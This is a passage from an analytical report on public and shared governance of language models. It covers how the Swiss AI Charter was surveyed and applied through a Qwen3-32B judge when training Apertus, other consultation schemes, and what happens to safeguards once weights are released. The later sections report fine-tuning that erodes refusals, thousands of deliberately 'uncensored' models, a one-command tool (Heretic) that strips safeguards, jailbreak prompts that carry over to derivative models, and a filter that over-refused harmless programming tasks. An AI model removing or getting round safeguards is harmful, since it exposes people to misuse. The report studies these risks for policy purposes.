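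To test support for the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online survey service Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read each article and said how far AI chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always" to "definitely not". The reported average agreement, leaving out neutral answers, is 97.3%, but the rates published for the 11 articles average 96.4%. If neutral answers count as a lack of agreement, the figure falls to about 91%, which is still very high.

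The format made high agreement likely. Respondents gave one answer for each article, which could contain up to nine clauses. Under Article 3, for example, the AI should be courteous and avoid taking sides too soon. A respondent who wanted the AI to be courteous but take clear positions couldn't express that on the scale. The researchers also offered no competing version, and few people would disagree that answers should be clear and accurate.

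Respondents also ranked the articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of everything else, and ranked collective decision-making, long-term sustainability and the handling of value conflicts relatively low. The AI model that later applied the charter received the full text but not the rankings.

The charter survey is evidence that the charter would offend few Swiss residents, but it gave them no control over the text. Approving a finished text can be a meaningful form of consent, as it is in Swiss referendums, where voters usually haven't helped with the drafting. But those voters can block a constitutional amendment, and 100,000 citizens can demand a vote on an amendment of their own. Survey respondents had neither power. They were also asked about a "hypothetical principle" for chatbots in general, so they were giving an opinion on a standard, not authorising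 anyone to train Apertus on it.

### How a score from 1 to 9 reaches the weights

The charter influences training mainly through controversial questions. The developers used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, as a classifier to pick these out of a large set of questions. They then added questions from two other collections, bringing the controversial group to 72,698, about 16% of all the questions. The classifier matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL. Any two volunteers gave the same label in 66% of cases.

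A different AI model, trained on 26 million comparisons to capture general human preferences, scored answers to the other 84% of questions without using the charter. If the classifier wrongly labeled a question about abortion law as purely technical, the charter would not have been used to score the answers.

For each controversial question, training proceeded as follows:

1. Five models from Alibaba and the American company Meta wrote answers, and Apertus wrote ten.
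2. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9.
3. The developers averaged the ratings it considered, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave a 6 a 20% chance, a 7 a 50% chance and an 8 a 30% chance, the score was 7.1.
4. Qwen3-32B compared the five best answers in pairs to put them in order.
5. The training software turned the scores into rewards and adjusted the weights of Apertus.

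The reward depends on how an answer compares with the ten that Apertus wrote:

reward = number of those ten answers that score no higher / 10

Training then aims for this change in the probability that Apertus gives the answer:

ln(new probability / old probability) = (reward − b) / β

β limits how far the model may move from its starting point, and b is the reward at which an answer's probability stays the same. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average β of about 0.03 after adjusting for answer length, which puts b at about 0.9. An answer that equals or beats all ten should become much more likely, while one that beats only eight should become less likely.

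The judge's ranking of the best answers therefore matters most. If ten answers about an immigration referendum are all polite and accurate but differ in emphasis, Apertus will learn to write more like the one Qwen3-32B ranks highest.

The developers also used the charter in two smaller ways. Of the about 4.2 million examples in an earlier stage of training, 226 were questions and answers based on the charter. The developers also recommend a system prompt (instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation) that includes a summary of the charter. Anyone who runs Apertus can replace that prompt, but changing what the model learned from the scores requires further training.

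### A Chinese model interprets Swiss values

Applying the charter takes judgement because Article 3 calls for neutrality but also distinguishes between defending fundamental rights and taking a partisan position. Readers could disagree about whether a cautious answer on Tibet is properly neutral or fails to defend anyone's rights. Qwen3-32B's interpretation depends on training that Alibaba controlled and Chinese law constrained, so the model might give a high score to an answer that avoids the subject. Most Swiss controversies have nothing to do with China, but the Swiss survey does not protect against this possibility.

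The developers' main check of the scores didn't address this risk. They used Qwen3-32B to make good answers progressively worse, then tested whether the judge could rank the versions correctly. This shows that the judge can detect deliberately spoiled answers. To test whether it applies the charter as Swiss residents would, the developers could ask a panel of residents to score a few hundred answers and compare their scores with the judge's.

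Qwen3-32B, the judge, also gave no reasons for its scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues numbered the constitution's clauses so that the judge could base its evaluations on particular parts of the text, but they instructed it to reply with only a number, without thinking or explaining. With no explanation of why one answer beat another, it would be hard to hold such a judge to account, however good the constitution.

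There are practical reasons for using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Alibaba publishes its weights, so the Swiss team could run it without sending data abroad, and outsiders can repeat the scoring with a different judge. A Swiss or American judge would also have biases, and Apertus would have been scoring its own outputs. The developers could still have given residents some control by letting a panel review Qwen3-32B's most disputed rankings.

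In his April 2026 slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag describes "a diversity" of open-weight models as judges, whereas the 2025 report named one. Version 1.5 was in training at the time. Using several judges would reduce any one company's influence, unless the judges had learned the same biases from similar data. Schlag also notes that the developers train the model's behaviour without direct human feedback. People's preferences still enter indirectly through the model that scores uncontroversial answers, but they aren't specifically Swiss preferences.

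### What Apertus 1.5 changed

Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 with the charter renamed the Apertus Charter. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says the model "strengthens adherence" to the charter but doesn't explain how the developers achieved or measured this. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the page for the smaller model, refers users to the charter for the principles that govern the model's answers. Neither source describes a change to the charter's articles or a new public consultation.

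The 2025 report promised a more democratic process in which other institutions and communities would help revise the charter. Dropping "Swiss" from the name makes such a process more important. The new name suits a model with users in many countries, but only Swiss residents took part in the survey.

The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) counts open values as one of five parts of full openness, along with open weights, data, code and training recipes. Publishing the charter lets people compare a model's answers with its stated principles. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that the original Apertus reproduced biases found in large commercial systems, although answers should avoid harmful stereotypes under Article 4 of the charter, which had near-unanimous support.

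The developers have since gained another source of public input. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton made Apertus 1.5 available in its Lumo assistant. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), this gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Users may reveal problems that a survey about abstract principles would miss, though the researchers still decide which complaints call for a change.

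### OpenAI's rules and community models

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its existing Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it.

Where the public input disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI drafted changes. It adopted some and set others aside, including one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting. That may well have been the safer choice, but it shows that the company kept a veto. The input led to limited amendments to a company document, and OpenAI still had to train its models to follow them.

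OpenAI also released CoVal, a dataset that pairs questions with the criteria people used to judge the answers. These criteria are more specific than the general principles in a charter. Two people may both want an AI to respect personal choice but disagree about how it should answer a user who plans to stop taking prescribed medicine. Huang and colleagues had recognised this weakness of general principles in their own experiment and suggested asking people to judge particular cases. Other developers can use CoVal to train or test a model but are not obliged to.

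The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the 2023 experiment, has also developed community models, which let a group propose and vote on rules for its own chatbot. A patients' association, for example, doesn't have to persuade a national sample that its priorities matter. This approach resembles Tapestry's plan for derivative models.

The group still depends on a model that someone else trained. Members can quickly change rules that the chatbot receives as instructions, but the underlying model may follow them only partly. Its developer may also have trained it to refuse some requests that the group wants to allow. These refusals can protect outsiders if the group votes for dangerous rules.

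### Survey answers and open-ended behaviour

Project Tapestry has tested whether further training can fit a model to a particular culture. The training changed the model's answers to survey questions but not its behaviour in open-ended tasks. This finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for the project. For example, a model might learn to choose the answer most people in a country would give to a question about family duty, but still give the same advice as before to a user with an elderly parent.

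The result weakens claims about values that rest only on fixed questions. The 2023 experiment measured bias with a standard set of questions and political opinions with survey questions, so its finding on bias may be weak evidence of how the models behave in longer conversations. The researchers also found differences in open-ended answers, such as the one about the moon landing, but they had written those prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions. The paid raters, who could talk to both models more freely, noticed little difference.

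In the Swiss case, the judge scored complete answers during training, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. But the 97.3% measures opinions of the text, not of Apertus's answers. OpenAI's participants ranked complete answers, which gave them a better idea of what they were choosing. Even so, a revised rule might not change the model's behaviour in conversations unlike the ones they saw.

In a fairer test of public influence, the original participants would use two models for a few weeks, without knowing which one had been trained on their principles, and then say which they preferred.

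### A constitution open to repeated revision

Each of these consultations produced a text at one point in time. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a procedure for revising a constitution repeatedly, with a future Danish public model as the example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones. A committee of citizens and developers would decide what to adopt and return to disputed provisions at regular intervals.

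Each provision would have one of three labels:

- Settled, if the committee reaches agreement.
- Contested, if people still disagree after informed discussion. The disagreement must be about values and must belong to a social group, not just a few individuals. The constitution then includes the minority's version alongside the main text.
- Underdetermined, if the constitution deliberately leaves a question open, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

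Keeping the minority's text addresses a weakness of group-aware consensus, which discards any principle that one group opposes. It would also let observers notice if the same group lost every time. But a model has to answer users' questions, and on a contested provision it could describe several views, follow the majority's version by default or refer the matter to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to those who train and deploy the model, which gives them considerable power over the issues that divide people most.

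Beltoft and colleagues tested this procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens. Nobody has yet run it with real citizens and a real model. Beltoft and colleagues leave such a trial, with repeated training, to future work.

Some simulated citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, and others flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and the procedure as robust if at least 95% of runs succeeded. By this standard, the procedure tolerated up to 55% malicious citizens when they all pushed harmful provisions, and up to 80% when they all made false claims.

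The composition of the committee explains much of this. Malicious members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and honest ones do so by mistake 15% of the time. If half the citizens are malicious, a typical committee has 12.5 malicious members and 37.5 honest ones, so the expected number of votes for a harmful provision is

12.5 × 0.95 + 37.5 × 0.15 = 17.5

The provision needs 25 votes to pass and will usually fail. If every citizen is malicious, the expected number of votes rises to 27.5, so it will usually pass.

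The simulation treats every developer as well-intentioned. Under this assumption, giving developers three-quarters of the seats makes the constitution almost perfectly safe, however many citizens are malicious. But people want public control partly because they don't trust developers to act in the public's interest. A useful extension would be to make some developers self-interested and measure how many citizen seats it takes to stop them.

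A backlog also formed when no participants were malicious. The committee could handle 20 items a round, and an average of 465 were waiting after 100 rounds. Only 77% of harmless proposals entered the constitution. A real committee would need enough staff and time to avoid a similar backlog, or a way to put urgent safety problems first.

Beltoft and colleagues criticise Anthropic for moving away from their ideal. The company's 2023 constitution borrowed short rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its current one, whose main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, mostly sets out broad values and the reasoning behind them. Beltoft and colleagues object because the company now justifies its principles itself and because other developers can't easily adopt single sections. But they also want every provision to come with reasons, and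 they say every rule in the current constitution does.

A revised constitution affects a model's weights only when someone retrains the model. Swiss AI plans to release new weights for Apertus at least twice a year, partly to act on requests to delete personal data. The developers could revise the charter on the same schedule and, with each release, publish the objections they rejected.

### How binding the input was

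Beltoft and colleagues recommend judging participation by a "ladder" that the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. The lowest rungs cover exercises staged to legitimise decisions that others have already made. Consultation with no duty to act on the results is higher, and shared or full control is at the top. The table ranks the four trials from most to least binding.

| Trial | What participants decided | What others controlled |
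|---|---|---|
| Community models | The rules for their own chatbot | The underlying model and its limits |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which of the moderated statements had enough support | Moderation, the cut-off, the wording and any commercial use |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Nothing directly; their rankings prompted amendments | Which amendments to adopt and how to train on them |
| Swiss AI Charter | Nothing directly; they rated finished articles | The text, the judge and any revision |

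The middle two experiments would change places in a ranking by influence on products that people use. The 2023 votes largely determined a research model's constitution, and Anthropic carried one principle over to Claude 3. OpenAI's participants had less control over the wording, but their views changed rules for models with hundreds of millions of users.

The Danish proposal would rank above consultation if its committee's decisions could bind the developers. But the developers would hold half the seats, so they could block most changes by voting together, and only a trial would show how often they did.

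Developers could make consultations like the Swiss and OpenAI ones more binding without handing over full control. They could announce beforehand how much opposition would lead them to remove a principle, have an outside body count the votes, and publish a reason whenever they overrule the result on safety grounds.

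## What happens to safeguards after a shared model is released

The Apertus Charter influences how the official model behaves, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove that influence with further training. The developers also leave part of the safety work to users, who may not do it.

### Safety work left to deployers

The developers of Apertus promised a personal data filter for the model's first version. People could ask the developers to delete their details, and the developers would publish a file that users could apply to the model's output. According to the usage policy, as quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the file would contain hash values, which let software recognise a piece of text without storing it in readable form. A July 2026 copy of the download page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, strongly advises deployers to download and apply the filter every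 six months, but also states that "Currently no output filter is provided."

Version 1.5 has no output filter either. Swiss AI instead removes the data from its training pipeline and advises users to switch to new weights every six months. But the developers built version 1.5 by training the 1.0 weights further, so cleaning the newer data doesn't undo what the model had already learned. The Goldfish objective makes the model less likely to repeat a whole passage, but the model could still have learned a single fact about a person.

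No deployer could follow the original advice, so nobody can tell whether they would have. There is a little evidence on whether deployers update. The German hosting company Gosign was still running the first version in late September 2026, according to its model catalogue, which also listed version 1.5. The newer version had come out two months earlier, so Gosign was still within the recommended six months.

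Anyone who downloads version 1.5 from the official page must now give the developers an email address and username, so the developers can warn them directly about a fault. The list doesn't cover everyone who gets the model elsewhere. The maker of *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion, voluntarily kept the step in which users accept the licence, but contact details collected there probably go to that maker, not the developers. A participant in the forum discussion argued that people who receive a redistributed copy need to comply only with the permissive Apache licence, not the usage policy. If so, the advice about personal data may never reach them.

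Hernández-Cano and colleagues also warn that Apertus needs "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing" before anyone deploys it. The Zurich agency Liip did this testing, but the Apache licence doesn't oblige other deployers to do the same.

Deployers of Prelude would have to add every safeguard themselves, because the model has no refusal behaviour. In July, the OpenEuroLLM consortium described the unfinished versions as research material, unsuitable for production, and it now advises against using the finished model for high-stakes decisions. The finished model is only days old, so it is too early to know whether anyone has ignored the warning.

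Project Tapestry has not yet released a model, but its plans go furthest in leaving safety work to participants. According to the AI Alliance's account of the Paris meeting, this work "can happen locally" after each participant has received the shared base model. A national laboratory may well know better than a central team which requests are dangerous in its own language. But a participant with little money could skip the work, and the consortium hasn't decided which protections the base model must have.

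### Licence terms that disappear downstream

A licence is the main tool a project has for passing its rules on to strangers. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested how often those rules survive when programmers build a model into software:

1. They collected the details of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, up to April 2025, and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes".
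2. They searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models.
3. They analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.
4. They compared the licence of each model with the licences in the project that used it.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project's licence, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's terms under the study's rules. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model, were kept least often. Only 0.4% of links from models with these licences led to a licence of the same kind. Copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, were kept in 25.3% of cases.

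The headline figure depends heavily on how one defines a violation.

| Rules for deciding whether two licences conflict | Share of links in conflict |
|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues' own rules, which cover machine-learning licences | 35.5% |
| Rules behind the EU's licensing assistant | 3.2% |
| Rules from an earlier study of models and software | 1.1% |

Most of the gap comes from machine-learning licences, which account for about 110,700 of the conflicts. Without them, the rate under Jewitt and colleagues' rules falls to about 5%. They have good reason to include these licences, since many require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions. But many of the programs probably download the model from Hugging Face when they run, instead of containing a copy. The program's licence then covers only its own code, and the model's terms are still on its Hugging Face page.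 It's debatable whether this breaks the model's licence.

The study also examined programs' licences rather than their behaviour, and a program that omits BLOOM's list of forbidden uses may never do anything on the list. Most of the conflicts seem more likely to result from carelessness than defiance, because changing the program's licence would resolve 86.4% of them.

Licence restrictions also usually loosen as people make derivatives of a model, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models. Yet *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with usage policies are replacing unrestricted ones among the models people download.

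The website hosting a model can enforce its licence terms without a lawsuit. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed voice models related to Xi Jinping, and its staff cited the licence of the underlying project. In that case the platform, rather than the project, decided what the terms meant.

### Safeguards in derivative models

Some safeguards disappear by accident. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises evidence from several model families that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Refusals depend on a small part of the model's internal structure, which training for another task can overwrite. A canton that fine-tuned Apertus on its old translations could therefore weaken the model's refusals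 without noticing.

The loss of safeguards is difficult to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 versions made from two base models and two sets of training data. Their harmfulness scores changed, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. A deployer who tests a derivative only once might therefore get a reassuring result by luck.

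An organisation choosing a derivative may also know little about how someone else trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 small public models from the position of an organisation that has to deploy, block or patch a model without knowing fully how it was trained. The researchers favoured well-documented models, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many derivatives are unsafe.

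Other people remove safeguards on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their safeguards deliberately removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Others published 8,164 compressed copies of these models to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new uncensored models appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

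10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended these models. It classified a quarter of them, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate uses. Its keyword search would have missed models whose makers don't advertise what they removed, and some of the classifications, which were made with GPT-5, may be wrong. Even so, the counts are strong evidence that publishing weights makes safeguards optional.

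Based on 10a Labs' figures, roughly three-quarters of the altered models come from four families, each made by a single company: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Sole control before release didn't enable these companies to keep the safeguards in place afterwards, so the altered models are not evidence against shared control.

Finding every affected derivative is also difficult. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that makers of derivatives can choose whether to name the parent model, and that no system checks what they report. Derivatives inherit weaknesses, so prompts designed to defeat the parent model's safeguards work better on them than prompts designed against an unrelated model. If the Apertus developers discovered such a weakness, they couldn't compile a full list of the models that had inherited it.

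### What this means for charters enforced by licence

A charter enforced only by licence mostly binds people who already want to comply. BLOOM's restrictions do little against someone who strips out the model's safeguards and republishes it under another name. With Apertus and Prelude there is even less to enforce, because the Apache licence lets people modify a model however they like.

The trade in stripped models is vulnerable because it relies heavily on a few accounts and services. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and much of the software gets its models through one distribution service, Ollama. A consortium might enforce its terms more effectively by persuading Hugging Face and Ollama to act than by suing individual users. 10a Labs is pessimistic about removals because copies survive on other accounts and sites. This makes a complete recall doubtful,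 but removals could still reduce use by making copies harder to find.

Safeguards built in before release may last longer. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall, but cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the original training data prevents misuse more reliably. A consortium controls that step, but its members would have to agree on what to leave out. A medical partner, for example, might need text about toxins that another partner considers too dangerous.

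### What outsiders can find in an open model

Full openness gives outsiders a better chance of noticing what the developers missed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used saved versions of OLMo 3, a fully open model from Ai2, to track how often it gave unsafe answers at different stages of training. Researchers with only the finished weights couldn't have found the stage where its behaviour changed. In a cruder test of a public project, outsiders compared weights and found that Rio de Janeiro's "sovereign" model was a blend of two existing models, according to *Government AI claims need tensor-level audits* (2026), from the podcast The Harness.

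Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources and computing use. The average score was about 41. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index included no shared projects.

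The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin does include them in a narrower comparison, which grades the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gave these grades at the start of December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a French company | A+ | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM-France, an open community | A | A+ |
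| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B | Poland's digital ministry | B+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Public and community projects get good grades for disclosure, but a private company has the best grades, so good disclosure doesn't require shared control. DeepSeek's low grades again show that open weights aren't enough to ensure good disclosure. AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to lack a required summary, all from companies.

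Apertus 1.5 started with lower grades. In August, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it a C and a C+ because the developers said they had used web crawlers but provided no details. The section on crawled data scored 2% for transparency. AIAL's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* reports that the score had risen to 80% by December, so the developers had apparently supplied the missing information. They had already replied to an earlier assessment, and AIAL's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) calls them "very forthcoming". This is one of the clearest examples of a shared project making a correction after outside criticism, though it corrected a document rather than a model.

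The European Open Source AI Index measures how much of a model its developers release. In August 2026 it ranked Apertus second, BigScience's BLOOMZ third and the publicly funded EuroLLM fourteenth. Proton's assistant Lumo, which began offering Apertus a month later, ranked last. People who use an open model through a service may still learn little about how the service works.

A project could earn top marks on all these measures without anybody having tested its model for dangerous answers.

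### Switching a model off

Lucie, a government-backed French chatbot built by a consortium, is the best-documented case of a shared project withdrawing a release. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) credits the model to the OpenLLM-France community, led by the software company Linagora. Soon after the chatbot went online in January 2025, it described cow's eggs as a healthy food and calculated 5 × (3 + 2) as 17, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron-Backed AI Chatbot Pulled For Producing Nonsensical Answers*. *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World "Au Revoir"* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the chatbot went offline within days and that Linagora admitted releasing it too soon.

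Shared development evidently didn't prevent a quick response. It helped that Lucie ran on a website its operators could close, and that Linagora was prepared to answer for it in public. The faults were also embarrassing and easy to see, and a subtle fault that harmed a few people might not have drawn the same reaction. The project continued, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie* lists a version 1.1 from February 2025 that anyone can download. If that version has a serious fault, closing a website won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

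Anthropic had more control over Claude Fable 5, a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the company had trained a new filter against the kind of request that prompted the ban. The filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

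Nobody could cut off access to Apertus after its release, because people keep their own copies. On the other hand, a hospital running it on its own computers wouldn't lose the model overnight because of a foreign government's order.

A company can also abuse its power to change a closed model for every user. Two days before the suspension, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had reversed hidden restrictions after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users of a closed service have to infer such changes from its answers because they can't compare versions of the weights, as they could if the weights were published.

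### Separating open release from shared control

Most shared language models also have open weights, so problems caused by releasing the weights can be mistaken for problems with shared governance. Comparing examples of shared and non-shared models, each with open and closed weights, helps to separate the two causes.

| Who controls the official model | Weights kept private | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
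| One company | Claude Fable 5: Anthropic can suspend or change it for everyone | Llama and Qwen: Meta and Alibaba can't recall altered copies |
| Several parties | Transkribus: READ-COOP can replace a model on its own servers | Apertus: the developers can offer new weights but can't recall old ones |

Whether anyone can repair every copy of a model depends on whether the model has been published for download, not on who governs it. READ-COOP has much the same technical power over its models as Anthropic has over Claude, and Meta has as little power over downloaded copies of Llama as the Swiss universities have over Apertus. The benefits of inspection also come mainly from publication. Ai2 alone controls OLMo, yet outsiders could study its training more closely than that of most models.

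Shared control could still affect how quickly the people in charge respond and whose complaints they take seriously. To measure this, researchers would need to compare repairs at shared and single-owner projects that release their models in the same way. Lucie's quick withdrawal is encouraging, but it is one case, and it involved a hosted service with an obvious leader.

A consortium can choose whether to release its model's weights or keep the model on its own servers. If the hospitals in a cancer network hosted their model themselves, they could withdraw a faulty version from every clinic at once, but patients and outside researchers would find it harder to discover the fault. The hospitals could make faults easier to find by giving independent testers access to the weights under contract, provided the testers were free to publish their findings.
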